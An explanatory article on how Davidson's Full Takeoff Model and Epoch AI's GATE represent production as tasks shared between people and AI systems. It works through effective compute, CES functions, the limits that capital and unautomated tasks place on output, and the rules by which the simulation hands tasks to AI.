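# How compute-based models of AI takeoff build production out of tasks: Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE

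## What are these two models, and why do they divide work into tasks?

The Full Takeoff Model (FTM) and GATE are computer simulations of how progress in artificial intelligence and economic growth could speed each other up. In both, more computing power and better algorithms let AI systems do more of the work that people do now. That work raises output or speeds up research, and part of the gain pays for more computing power. Economists have long used models of this type for ordinary machinery. The two simulations add an account of what it takes to train and run an AI system.

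Tom Davidson designed the FTM for a report that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving, published in June 2023. Jaime Sevilla, Eduardo Infante Roldán and others at the research group Epoch AI wrote the code. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how much time will pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He ran the model 10,000 times with different guesses for its inputs. Among the runs that reached full automation by 2100, half made the passage in under 2.9 years, a tenth in under 0.8 years and another tenth in more than 12.5. The median date for full automation was 2043. (The web page that sets out the equations, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, gives 2045 and 3.6 years, so the decimals deserve little weight.)

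Epoch AI built GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Ege Erdil started the project and built the prototype, Tamay Besiroglu coordinated it, and Epoch AI's documentation also credits Sevilla and Roldán, who had coded the FTM. The model computes how investment, consumption, growth and the share of tasks that AI performs change over time. In its launch post, *GATE* (March 2025), Epoch AI reported that investment in computing could pass 10% of world GDP, about fifty times the level at the time, and that growth during the years of automation could be 2 to 20 times the recent average of roughly 3% a year.

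The two models' results need to be read differently because the models determine investment differently. Davidson assumes growth rates for AI spending, with faster rates once AI could automate about 6% of tasks and the world "wakes up" to its value. In GATE, an imaginary planner picks the investment path that gives households the most valuable consumption over time. GATE's investment figures are therefore closer to an estimate of how much investment would be worthwhile than to a prediction of what firms will do. With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic.

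### Effective compute and takeoff speed

Both models need a single measure of how much AI the world can build and run, and both use effective compute: physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The unit of physical computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. If the algorithms of 2025 get as much out of one FLOP as the algorithms of 2020 got out of ten, then one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten. For the largest training run, meaning the biggest computation that anyone has spent on producing an AI system, Davidson writes:

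effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The three terms multiply, so their growth rates add. In an example from Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, spending grows at 30% a year and hardware and software grow at 40% each. Effective compute then grows at 110% a year, compounded continuously, and takes about 13 years to rise a millionfold.

*GATE* (2025), the technical paper behind Epoch AI's model, applies the same idea to the world's whole stock of AI computing, which the planner divides between training new systems and running existing ones. In this model, a better algorithm helps every chip already installed, but a better chip design helps only chips bought later. The studies that Epoch AI cites found that algorithmic progress halves the computation needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. Davidson deliberately assumed slower progress, with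 the efficiency of algorithms that matter to general AI doubling every 2.5 years. Neither model counts data as a separate input, and Davidson lists this as a limitation of his.

"Takeoff speed" is a duration in Davidson's main measure, so a smaller number means a faster takeoff. The clock starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and stops when that share reaches 100%. Several words in that definition carry precise meanings:

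- A cognitive task is any part of a job that the human brain does, or that someone could in principle do remotely. A plumber's work includes some: looking at the leak, choosing a plan, deciding on the next movement.
- The percentages weight each task by what people earned while doing it in 2020.
- "Readily" means that organizations would profit from adapting their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.
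- To "automate" a task takes more than the ability to perform it. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does the task.

Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. With a 5% threshold, a single success such as self-driving vehicles might be enough to mark the start of takeoff, and with a 50% threshold, the economy might already be changing drastically by then. He estimates that automating 20% would be worth about $10 trillion a year. Other writers define takeoff differently. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, it is the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond it.

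Takeoff lasts as long as it takes to cross the FLOP gap, the extra effective compute needed to train AI that can do everything rather than 20% of everything. Davidson's best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000. In his simplest calculation, with human investment alone, the largest training run grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts eight years. A more careful treatment of investment and its bottlenecks lengthens this to twelve. When he then lets AI do part of the work of research and production before it can do all of it, takeoff shortens to about five years. The task-based part of the model accounts for this drop.

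### A gradual passage from people to AI

The *Takeoff speeds report* uses two imagined worlds to explain why tasks are needed. In one, people do practically all the research that improves AI software, and progress depends on the number of researchers. In the other, AI systems do practically all of it, and progress depends on how many copies the available chips can run.

The two are far apart. Davidson supposes that some 20,000 good researchers now double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which makes 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. He multiplies this by 100, since discoveries get harder to find, and arrives at 4 million researcher-years by the time AI can do every cognitive task. If the chips could then run 100 million AI researchers, each as productive as a person, the next doubling would take about two weeks by simple division. (Davidson writes "~1 months".)

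A forecast of takeoff has to connect these worlds, and the obvious shortcuts do it badly. Choosing a single date on which AI replaces everybody puts all the acceleration on that date and leaves out the years in which AI can do half the job. Counting AI systems as extra workers doesn't work either, because a system that writes good code but can't decide which experiment to run is not a fraction of a researcher in any simple sense, and even a billion copies of it couldn't make that decision.

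Dividing the work into tasks gets around both difficulties. AI does all of some tasks and none of others, and the share of tasks automated, f, measures how far automation has gone. Production depends on people when f = 0, on AI when f = 1, and on both in between, in a way that a formula can describe. The transition is gradual in that f doesn't jump, but Davidson stresses that it may still be quick, because f rises as fast as effective compute allows.

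The drawback is that nobody can count the tasks in a real economy. Davidson concedes that such measures run some risk of being "made-up concepts derived from a growth model but not grounded in reality". Both models also use a fixed list of tasks, though new tasks keep appearing in real economies.

### Where the device comes from

Economists modeled production as a set of tasks decades before anyone applied the idea to AI takeoff. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, name a 1961 paper by Champernowne as the first model in which many tasks make up final output and either a worker or a machine can do each one. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, used the idea in a theory of growth to explain why rich countries adopt labor-saving machines that poor countries don't. He argued that a machine is worth its price only where the labor it replaces is expensive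 enough.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, restate the simplest version of Zeira's model. Output is a product of task quantities, each with a fixed exponent:

Y = A · X₁^α₁ · X₂^α₂ · … · Xₙ^αₙ

The exponents sum to one, and A is the general level of technology. This is a Cobb-Douglas function, the most common production function in economics. A unit of labor makes a unit of any task that is not yet automated, and a unit of capital makes a unit of any task that is. When producers allocate capital K and labor L to maximize output, the function simplifies (up to a constant) to Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α), where α is the combined exponent of the automated tasks, so automation is simply a rise in α.

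If automation raises α, it should raise both capital's share of income, which equals α, and long-run growth per worker, which equals g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of A. Raising α from a third to a half, for example, would raise capital's share to a half and increase growth by a third. Two centuries of automation should therefore have produced a clear upward trend in both, but in the United States both were roughly steady for most of the twentieth century.

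Aghion and colleagues' remedy draws on William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that the industries with the fastest productivity gains tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Farming, for example, became much more productive and is now a small share of GDP. Aghion and colleagues argue that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". To model this, they replaced the Cobb-Douglas function with one in which tasks are poor substitutes for each other.

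According to its documentation, the FTM draws on their chapter and on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast, which used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate the computation needed to train transformative AI. Davidson thinks a model that Hanson published in 2000 is perhaps the closest to his own. The FLOP gap in GATE comes from Davidson.

### The CES function

Picture every task as a point on a line from 0 to 1, so that a stretch of length 0.3 holds 30% of the tasks. Let xᵢ be the amount of work that goes into task i. The total, T, is

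T = [ ∫₀¹ xᵢ^ρ di ]^(1/ρ)

This is a CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution". It raises the amount of each task to the power ρ, averages over all the tasks, and undoes the power at the end. Doubling the work on every task doubles T. The substitution parameter ρ settles how far plenty in one task makes up for scarcity in another:

- At ρ = 1 the tasks are perfect substitutes and T is the ordinary average. Only the total amount of work matters.
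- As ρ approaches 0, T becomes the geometric average, and the function is Cobb-Douglas.
- Below 0 the tasks are complements, and the scarcest ones weigh most heavily on the result.
- As ρ falls toward minus infinity, T approaches the amount of the scarcest task alone, like a chain with its weakest link.

Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), instead of ρ. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers increase the relative amount they use by σ%. When σ is below one, the amount rises by less than the price falls, so the cheaper task's share of spending falls, which is Baumol's observation applied to two tasks. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, or σ of about 0.67. GATE's default ρ is −0.65, or σ of about 0.61, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025).

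An elasticity below one is a modeling choice that not everyone in this literature makes. Nakamura and Zeira's model requires an elasticity above one, because new tasks keep appearing in it and firms would otherwise have no reason to adopt them. Their argument is weaker for models with a fixed list of tasks.

### People on some tasks, digital workers on the rest

Suppose AI performs the tasks from 0 to f and L people perform the rest. GATE measures AI labor in digital workers, where the number of digital workers, N, is the number of human workers who would get through as much of the AI's tasks as the AI systems do. Each group spreads evenly over its own tasks, which is the best arrangement when all tasks count equally. With ρ below 1, each extra worker on a task adds less than the one before, so moving a worker from a crowded task to a thinly staffed one raises the total.

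Every automated task therefore gets N/f digital workers and every other task gets L/(1−f) people. The integral now covers a stretch of length f with one constant value and a stretch of length 1−f with another, which leaves

T = [ f·(N/f)^ρ + (1−f)·(L/(1−f))^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

Aghion and colleagues derive the same expression with machines in place of digital workers. Their derivation requires more machines per automated task than people per remaining task, N/f > L/(1−f). If AI labor is scarcer than that, it is better for some people to keep doing tasks that AI could take over, and the formula no longer describes the best division of work.

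Before automation, T was 1. If half the tasks are then automated (f = 0.5), with L = 1 and N = 100, each automated task gets 200 units of work. Each human task gets 2, because people have left half their former tasks and moved their work to the other half. The unit of people can be one person or the whole human workforce, since only the ratio of N to L matters.

Under Cobb-Douglas, T is the geometric average of 200 and 2, the square root of 400, which is 20. With ρ = −0.5 the calculation runs

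T = [ 0.5 × 200^(−0.5) + 0.5 × 2^(−0.5) ]^(−2) = [ 0.035 + 0.354 ]^(−2) ≈ 6.6

The people, the AI systems and the split of tasks are the same in both cases, yet one total is three times the other. The difference widens as the number of digital workers grows. With 10,000 digital workers, the Cobb-Douglas total is 200 and the total at ρ = −0.5 is 7.8. With a million, the totals are 2,000 and 7.98. At ρ = −0.5, the total never passes 8, however many digital workers are added.

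The two terms in the brackets show why. The 0.035 comes from the automated tasks and the 0.354 from the human ones. Because the power outside the brackets is negative, a larger term means less output. Adding digital workers can at most shrink the 0.035 toward zero, and it leaves the 0.354 unchanged. In economic terms, the automated tasks become so cheap that doing more of them barely raises output. If each group is paid what its last unit of work adds to output, about 9% of income in this example goes to digital workers, who do half the tasks, and 91% goes to people. Under Cobb-Douglas, each group would get half.

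### The ceiling

If N grows without limit while ρ is below zero, the automated term disappears and what remains is

ceiling = L · (1−f)^(1/ρ − 1)

With L = 1 this is (1−f)^(1/ρ − 1), the largest factor by which automating a share f of the tasks can multiply T. This factor is the product of two effects. First, people who leave the automated tasks move to the others and raise the amount of work on each by a factor of 1/(1−f), which is 2 in the example. Second, an unlimited supply of the automated tasks makes up for some of the scarcity of the human ones, which multiplies T by a further (1−f)^(1/ρ), or 4, for a total of 8. Davidson's own example on Open Philanthropy's original page uses the same numbers. In it, automating half of all tasks raises GDP by 2 to 8 times in a simplified economy without capital. The lower figure applies when AI only matches human output per task.

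| Share of tasks automated | AI only matches people per task | Unlimited AI, ρ = −0.5 | Unlimited AI, ρ = −0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 | 5.8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 | 34 |
| 90% | 10 | 1,000 | 345 |

The ceiling stays low for most values of f, then climbs steeply as f approaches 1. At 20% automation, even infinite AI labor does not quite double output, while at 90% it could multiply output a thousandfold. At f = 1, there is no human term and no ceiling, and T equals the amount of labor available. Takeoff therefore depends far more on how quickly f rises through the last stretch to 1 than on how many digital workers there are at the beginning.

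Aghion and colleagues use this same function to describe an economy that grows steadily. They assume that a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year, so f approaches 1 without reaching it. Labor still earns about two-thirds of income even when it performs hardly any of the tasks. In the FTM and GATE, by contrast, a finite amount of effective compute is enough to bring f to 1. Someone who doubts that AI will ever automate the last few percent of tasks can therefore accept the rest of either model and still not expect explosive growth.

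Output also depends on inputs other than T, such as buildings, machines and land. Both models add such inputs by nesting, which means placing one production function inside another. GATE puts T, the bundle of tasks, in a Cobb-Douglas function with capital and a fixed factor such as land, and gives T an exponent below one. If that exponent were two-thirds and the other inputs stayed fixed, the eightfold rise in T from the example would multiply output by four. Davidson instead makes capital a complement, so a shortage of it caps output even when AI performs every cognitive task.

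The largest structural difference between the models is which activities they divide into tasks. Davidson's model has a separate task-based production function for each of goods, hardware research and software research, so AI that takes over research tasks adds to research directly. GATE divides only the production of goods into tasks, and a share of the output pays for research.

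## What goes into each of Davidson's three production functions?

The FTM's production functions for goods, hardware research and software research share a two-level design. On the inner level, people and AI systems perform cognitive tasks, and a CES function combines the tasks into the bundle T. On the outer level, another CES function combines T with something that more thinking can't supply. For goods, that is physical capital, meaning buildings, machines and other equipment, and the outer level has the form

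Y = A · [ α·K^ρ + (1−α)·T^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is world output in a year, K is physical capital, and A is total factor productivity (the general level of technology). K and T both start at 1, so K = 2 means twice the capital of the starting year, and the weight α is capital's share of income at the start. The outer ρ describes how well thinking substitutes for equipment. It can differ from the inner ρ, which describes how well one cognitive task substitutes for another.

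| | Goods and services | Hardware research | Software research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner bundle | Cognitive work in producing goods | Cognitive work in designing chips | Cognitive work in improving algorithms |
| Outer input | Physical capital | Physical capital | Physical computation for experiments (accounts differ) |
| Capital's share | 50% | 30% | None |
| What the output changes | Investment in capital and chips | FLOP per dollar | Efficiency of algorithms |

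### The simple version and the simulated one

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson first teaches the functions in Cobb-Douglas form, which is simple enough to analyze on paper. Leaving out A, the function for goods is

Y = K^α · L^((1−α)(1−f)) · C^((1−α)f)

where L is the number of human workers and C is the effective compute that runs AI systems in the production of goods. This is what remains of the two-level function when ρ is 0 on both levels. The inner bundle becomes L^(1−f) · C^f and the outer level becomes K^α · T^(1−α), so substituting the bundle for T multiplies the exponents. (Davidson drops the constants, including the one that converts effective compute into digital workers.)

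As f rises from 0 to 1, C gradually replaces L. Capital's exponent stays at α because automation in this model moves work only from people to AI.

In a Cobb-Douglas function, each input adds its exponent times its own growth rate to the growth of output. Davidson uses this to ask when AI will contribute more than rising human investment. He takes 100% a year as a ballpark growth rate for effective compute and compares AI's contribution with the growth he expects from human investment once the world has woken up to AI:

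- In software research, human investment grows at 25% a year. The exponent on C is f, so AI contributes more once f passes 0.25.
- In hardware research, human investment grows at 17% and the exponent on C is 0.7f. The threshold is again about 0.25.
- Spending on chips grows at 22%. AI adds to it by raising world output, where the exponent on C is 0.5f, so the threshold is about 0.45.

The last threshold is higher mainly because capital has a larger share in goods. By the same arithmetic, AI alone would make world output grow by 30% a year at f = 0.6.

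These figures hold f constant. When f rises, output rises further, provided each automated task has more digital workers than each remaining task has people.

The simulation uses CES functions, according to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. In a CES function, an input's contribution to growth is its growth rate times its current share of income. With ρ below 0, that share shrinks as the input becomes plentiful, so the thresholds are higher. In the earlier example with half the tasks automated and 100 digital workers per person, the AI systems' share was 9% instead of 50%, so if the number of digital workers grew at 100% a year, T would grow at 9% a year. Davidson guesses that a realistic threshold for software research is about 0.35.

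The default ρ for each level of each function is unconfirmed, and harder to establish than the capital shares. The first part of the *Takeoff speeds report* mentions −0.5 only in a footnote on software research, which doesn't tie the value to either level. The published code, Epoch's *Full Takeoff Model*, takes its parameters from a separate spreadsheet that users can copy and change.

The outer values probably differ between functions, because Davidson chose parameters that make world output depend much more on physical infrastructure than research does. He bases this choice on a thought experiment in which someone copies the smartest human minds onto computers and runs billions of them at a hundred times normal speed. He thinks research would accelerate enormously, but that with existing technology these minds couldn't raise the supply of goods and services by nearly as much.

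### Goods and services

Davidson gives cognitive labor a 50% share and leaves the other 50% to capital. Workers receive about 65% of GDP in developed countries and about half worldwide, but those figures include pay for physical work. He argues that the physical part is small because, even in manual jobs, people earn most of their pay by knowing what to do. He concedes that 50% is too high for cognitive labor in the world economy, but says he cares more about the semiconductor industry, since the goods function also determines how fast chip production expands.

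The FTM has no physical labor. Every task that people perform counts as cognitive, and everything else belongs to capital. Once AI can do all cognitive tasks, people have no role left in the function, although someone or something would still have to do physical work such as plumbing. Davidson says a better model would include physical labor as a separate category and a second process by which robots take it over.

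The simulation divides the bundle into a few dozen tasks, which each earn an equal share of the bundle's income at the start. A task's weight is the percentage by which GDP rises when people do 1% more of it. The weights of all tasks, including those that capital performs, add up to one, because 1% more of everything gives 1% more output. If capital's share is 50%, a fifth of the cognitive tasks accounts for a tenth of world output.

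Davidson also gives AI systems a one-time productivity advantage over people, which differs between sectors:

- They don't sleep or take time off, which he counts as a factor of 3.
- They have better motivation, a factor of 2.
- They can think faster, a factor of 10, which he applies only to research.

Multiplied together, these factors make an AI system that matches human ability worth 6 people in goods production and 60 in research. Davidson considered a further factor of 100 because every AI system could be a copy of the most productive one. He left it out for goods because AI systems would lack the context of most people's jobs, and for research because researchers are already close to the top of the world's productivity range.

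### Why unlimited thinking raises output only fourfold

Capital is separate from the bundle of tasks because some production, such as building a house, requires physical inputs that no amount of cognitive labor can replace. If capital were one of the tasks AI could take over, full automation would remove the need for it.

Davidson remarks that if capital and technology stay fixed while cognitive labor grows to infinity, GDP rises only about fourfold. The outer function reproduces this figure. With K and A at 1, α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.5, it becomes

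Y = [ 0.5 + 0.5·T^(−0.5) ]^(−2)

As T grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and leaves 0.5^(−2), which is 4.

| Cognitive labor, T | Output at ρ = −0.5 | Output under Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 4 | Unlimited |

The first tenfold increase in cognitive labor more than doubles output, but increasing it from 100 to 1,000 adds only 14%. Davidson similarly says that going from 100 billion human-level AI systems to a trillion might raise GDP by much less than a factor of two.

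In general, this limit is α^(1/ρ), so it is sensitive to both parameters. With capital's share still at 50%, it would be 16 at ρ = −0.25 and only 2 at ρ = −1. With a share of 30% and ρ = −0.5, it would be 11. If Davidson calculated "about fourfold" with the 50% share, his outer ρ for goods was near −0.5, since values from −0.46 to −0.55 give limits that round to 4. This is good evidence that he used a value near −0.5, but it doesn't confirm that this is the simulation's default.

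The limit from capital comes on top of the limit from tasks that AI can't do. In the earlier example at ρ = −0.5, automating half the tasks multiplied T by a factor of 2 to 8. With capital fixed, output then rises by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.2. Once AI can do every task, the limit on T disappears, but the limit from capital remains and rises only when K or A does.

In the simulation, K does rise, because people reinvest part of what they produce. Davidson describes three stages. In the first, AI makes cognitive work abundant while that work still accounts for a large part of the economy, so output and reinvestment grow quickly. In the second, equipment becomes the scarce input, and more cognitive labor hardly raises output. The formula is then close to Y = 4·A·K, so output is proportional to capital. If people reinvest a fixed share of output, capital grows at a steady rate as long as technology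 stands still. In the third, better technology lets people accumulate capital faster and faster.

Davidson considers the last stage unrealistically slow. In the simulation, capital takes many decades to start doubling every year, but he expects that billions of AI systems could much sooner design robot factories that collectively copy themselves within a year. The fourfold limit is therefore better read as describing the months or years right after full automation than as a forecast of where the economy will stop.

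Because of this bottleneck, Davidson puts more weight on measures of what AI can do than on GDP. One such measure is the bundle T, which he calls cognitive output. He expresses it as the number of remote workers who would produce the same value, and he measures how long AI takes to go from doubling it to multiplying it by ten. With capital fixed, GDP rises only from 1.4 to 2.3 times its starting level over that period.

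### Hardware research

Chip designers need equipment too, because they have to test how materials behave and whether new designs work. Davidson gives capital a weight of 30% here, based on its share of research costs. The data cover research in general, and they put labor's share anywhere from 65% to 90%, depending on which categories of spending count as labor. A capital share of 10% would therefore also be defensible. In the simple version, the function is

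I = K^0.3 · L^(0.7(1−f)) · C^(0.7f)

The output, I, is the amount of research done in a year, not a number of chips or discoveries. A later step of the model converts this research into progress.

Unlike the goods function, the CES version accounts for duplicated effort, which economists call "stepping on toes". Researchers who work at the same time repeat some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the useful work. Davidson represents this by raising both research labor and research capital to a power, λ, before combining them. His best guess for λ is about two-thirds, so doubling both inputs raises I by a factor of about 1.6.

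The value of λ also explains the factor of 10 that he allows for faster thinking. A thousand researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so they get as much done as 1,000^(2/3), or 100, researchers with no duplication. A single AI system that runs a thousand times faster than a person avoids this duplication, so it does the work of 1,000 such researchers, 10 times as much.

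Limited equipment holds back hardware research less than it holds back the production of goods. If the outer ρ were −0.5 here too, unlimited cognitive labor could raise I at most 11-fold with the existing laboratories. At −0.25, the limit would be more than 120-fold. The thought experiment about copied minds suggests that ρ is closer to zero for hardware research than for goods, so the higher limit may be nearer to what Davidson had in mind.

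Davidson admits that his figure for the human workforce is too high. The simulation starts with 16 million people in hardware research in 2022 and 1.6 million in software research. He multiplied the world's population by the share of world output spent on each field, but researchers earn far more than the average person, so he thinks the true numbers are 10 to 100 times smaller. A larger workforce takes more digital workers to replace. Davidson expects the error to make little difference, because the size of the largest training run nearly always delays automation in the simulation, rather than a shortage of chips to run the trained systems.

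### Software research

Software research uses no physical capital, and its simple version is the shortest of the three:

I = L^(1−f) · C^f

At f = 1, research input is proportional to the effective compute that runs AI researchers. Davidson assumes that the share of the world's compute used this way quickly grows to about 10% once people recognize AI's value, because demand for better algorithms will be high. Computers also perform a small percentage of the tasks from the start, representing the calculations programmers already do with calculators and spreadsheets. This initial percentage has no material effect on the results.

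The simulation's treatment of experiments is less clear. To find out whether a new algorithm works, researchers usually have to train a system with it, which takes computation that more thinking can't replace. Davidson writes in the main text of the *Takeoff speeds report* that physical computation performs a constant fraction of the tasks. He counts this experiment compute in FLOP actually carried out, so better algorithms don't increase it. But in a footnote to an estimate of how fast AI could improve its own software, he writes that the simulation leaves out bottlenecks from computational experiments.

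The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* adds to the apparent inconsistency by listing capital as an input to all three functions. The statements would be consistent if experiment compute replaces capital in the software function and the footnote refers to an earlier version of the simulation, but this is a guess. The weight of experiment compute and its ρ are unconfirmed. They matter because, if ρ is below 0, a fixed number of chips would limit software research as fixed capital limits GDP, which affects whether software research can speed itself up without new hardware.

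### From research to better chips and algorithms

The model calculates progress from the total research input so far. Each time this total doubles, efficiency doubles r times. For hardware, efficiency means FLOP per dollar, and Davidson estimates that r is 5.2. Between 2006 and 2022, the FLOP per dollar of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, grew at 28% a year, while cumulative research spending on semiconductors grew at 5.4%. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives r. Other periods give values from 4.3 to 7.1.

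For software, Davidson uses 1.25, half the value he calculates from progress in image recognition, in keeping with the slower pace he assumes for general AI.

Neither value stays constant. Efficiency can't rise forever, so Davidson lowers r by an equal amount for every tenfold improvement, until r reaches zero at the physical limit. If r starts at 2 and the limit is six tenfold improvements away, r will be 1 after three improvements.

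Because progress depends on cumulative research, a surge in spending takes time to have its full effect. Davidson expects annual spending on hardware research to grow at 17% a year after the world wakes up to AI, compared with about 5% before. With r at 5.2, FLOP per dollar would eventually grow at 88% a year. But decades of earlier research make up most of the cumulative total. If annual spending has long grown at 5% and then switches to 17%, the total is growing at only about 12% a year a decade later. Davidson therefore puts the delay at more than ten years if only human investment rises. He worries that this is too pessimistic, because spending could jump at once rather than just grow faster. The delay matters much less for software, where he expects annual spending growth to rise only from 20% to 25%.

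### From output back to effective compute

World output feeds back into effective compute through purchases of chips. Davidson's equation for the world's stock of computing power is

stock next year = stock this year + world output × share spent on chips × FLOP per dollar

The world's effective compute is its entire stock of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and part of that compute goes into the largest training run. In the equation, FLOP per dollar applies only to the hardware people buy this year.

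As in GATE, a better algorithm therefore helps every installed chip immediately, because it is only code. A better chip design helps only after someone manufactures the new chips, which may first require building new machines or a new factory. The simulation also has an optional delay between finishing a design and starting production.

Suppose the existing stock is 100 and a year's production adds 50, in line with Davidson's assumption that the world owns about two years' worth of chips. Without progress, effective compute will be 150 next year. If FLOP per dollar doubles today, the new chips add 100 and the total is 200. If the efficiency of algorithms doubles today, effective compute rises to 200 immediately and to 300 next year.

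The difference also weakens a feedback loop in hardware research, in which better chips run more AI researchers, who design better chips. In the simple version, with all tasks automated and equipment and spending fixed, each doubling of FLOP per dollar comes faster than the last if (1−α)·r is greater than 1. With α at 0.3 and r at 5.2, the product is 3.6. But the AI researchers run on the whole stock of chips, which improves only as new ones arrive. In the CES version, fixed equipment would also limit how much research could be done each year, so the acceleration would last only if the equipment grew.

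Davidson ties chip spending to the goods function in a way he calls conservative. After the wake-up, the share of world output spent on chips grows about 19% a year until it reaches 10%. Adding normal economic growth of 3% gives the 22% growth in chip spending. If AI raises economic growth to 5%, chip spending grows at 24%. Chip factories therefore benefit from AI only as much as the average business does, although Davidson expects that companies would direct a large part of AI labor to building more of them. The simulation concentrates AI labor on chip design and algorithms but not on chip production, although design and production often overlap in reality.

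Growth in effective compute raises output in all three sectors in two ways. It allows larger training runs, which produce AI systems that can perform more of the tasks, and it allows more digital workers to run on the tasks that AI already performs. The higher output then leads to more effective compute.

### Research that AI doesn't speed up

AI in the FTM improves chips and algorithms but no other technology. Total factor productivity, A, follows a path that Davidson sets in advance. So AI systems that could do every cognitive task in medicine, energy or materials science would raise output by working in those industries, but would not speed up discoveries there.

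Davidson acknowledges that including general research would make takeoff faster, but he doubts the early effect would be large. Doubling the inputs to production doubles output right away. Research has a slower effect because doubling its inputs only doubles the pace of discovery, and the cumulative total takes years to double. Even then, technology improves by less than a factor of two. For the economy as a whole, he cites an estimate from the economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that r is about one-third, so doubling the cumulative total would raise productivity by only 26%.

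He also gives two reasons why he may be underrating general research. People eventually tire of more of the same goods and want new ones, which someone has to invent. AI may also face fewer social and regulatory obstacles in a laboratory than in a hospital or a school. The omission matters most after full automation, when the limit on GDP depends on how fast technology and capital can grow. It matters less for Davidson's main measure of takeoff speed, which stops at full automation and depends mainly on chips and algorithms.

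## How do people and AI systems divide the tasks in Davidson's model?

To use the three production functions, the simulation has to determine which tasks AI performs in each year. AI takes over a task when it meets two conditions:

- **Training:** someone has carried out a training run with enough effective compute to produce AI that can do the task.
- **Runtime:** there is enough runtime compute, meaning computation for running trained systems, to replace all the people who do the task.

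In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson illustrates the runtime condition with email. Suppose people write a billion emails a day. An AI system that writes good emails meets the training condition, but if the available chips can produce only 100 million emails a day, people will go on writing most of them. Once AI output rises a little above a billion, it makes economic sense for all the email writers to move to tasks that AI can't do yet. Earlier automation increases the amount of AI needed to automate later tasks. If the former email writers have taken up coding, for example, there are more coders to replace.

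In the simulation, AI takes over a task as soon as the conditions are met. The simulation also ignores the cost of running the AI. Davidson's reason is that a chip that rented for $1 an hour could perform about 10^14 FLOP per second, and a common estimate for the human brain is 10^15, so running that much computation would cost about $10 an hour. His central figure for AI that can do everything is a hundred times higher, at 10^17 FLOP per second. That would cost $1,000 an hour at the same prices, so his argument relies on chips and algorithms improving before such AI arrives. He adds that heavy demand could push chip prices back up, and that the first AI able to do a task may be very expensive to run.

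### When people keep a task that AI can do

The runtime condition follows from the two-group formula, which gives each automated task N/f digital workers and each remaining task L/(1−f) people. The formula can also be written as

T^ρ = f^(1−ρ) · N^ρ + (1−f)^(1−ρ) · L^ρ

and its rate of change with respect to f is

(1−ρ) · [ (N/f)^ρ − (L/(1−f))^ρ ]

With ρ below zero, a fall in T^ρ means a rise in T. Handing over another task therefore raises T only if AI output per automated task, N/f, exceeds human output per remaining task, L/(1−f). This holds when f < N/(N+L). AI therefore performs either the share of tasks it has the training to do or N/(N+L), whichever is smaller.

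Suppose there are 100 people and AI can do half the tasks, but the chips can run only 25 digital workers. Without AI, every task gets 100 units of work and T is 100. If AI did every task it could, each automated task would get 50 units and each remaining task 200. With ρ at −0.5, T would fall to 89 because the automated tasks would get too little work. T is highest when AI does 25/125, or 20%, of all tasks. Every task then gets 125 units, and T rises to 125. People do the other 80%, including the 30% that AI could do.

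The number of digital workers needed rises steeply with f. For every 100 people, it takes more than 25 digital workers for AI to take over 20% of the tasks, 100 for half, 900 for 90% and 9,900 for 99%. These thresholds don't depend on ρ, which affects only how much output changes when a task passes to AI.

### Where the people and the chips go

When AI takes over a task in the simulation, the people who did it move at once to the remaining tasks in the same sector and spread evenly over them. If five equally important tasks remain, each gets 20% of their time. Nobody is unemployed until AI can do everything. Davidson calls this instant reallocation unrealistic. He thinks it suits a coding assistant that speeds up one part of a programmer's job, but not a system that replaces truck drivers altogether. Adding delays would slow takeoff, but he expects the effect to be small because most of the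 acceleration comes from AI research, where he doubts that AI will take over whole jobs one at a time.

Davidson sets the number of people in each sector by assumption, so workers don't move from goods production to chip design when research becomes more valuable. At the start, 0.02% of the world's population works in software research and 0.2% in hardware research. Davidson caps spending on hardware research at 3% of world output, which was about $2.5 trillion a year when he wrote. That was about 35 times actual spending, which would take some twenty years to reach the cap at the growth rate he assumes.

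Davidson also sets the division of compute in advance, whereas the planner in *GATE* chooses the best one. Software research soon gets about 10% of the world's compute. The largest training run can also grow to about 10% of what all the world's chips could compute in a year, for example by using 30% of the chips for four months.

In 2022, the largest known training run was far below that limit. An estimate that Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology made for Davidson in about ten hours implies that the world's chips could perform between 2×10^28 and 2×10^29 FLOP a year, depending on which chips count. A tenth of that is roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times the largest run. Davidson expected spending on the largest run to increase 400-fold by 2030 and the world's AI chips only fivefold, which would leave the limit between 10 and 100 times the largest run.

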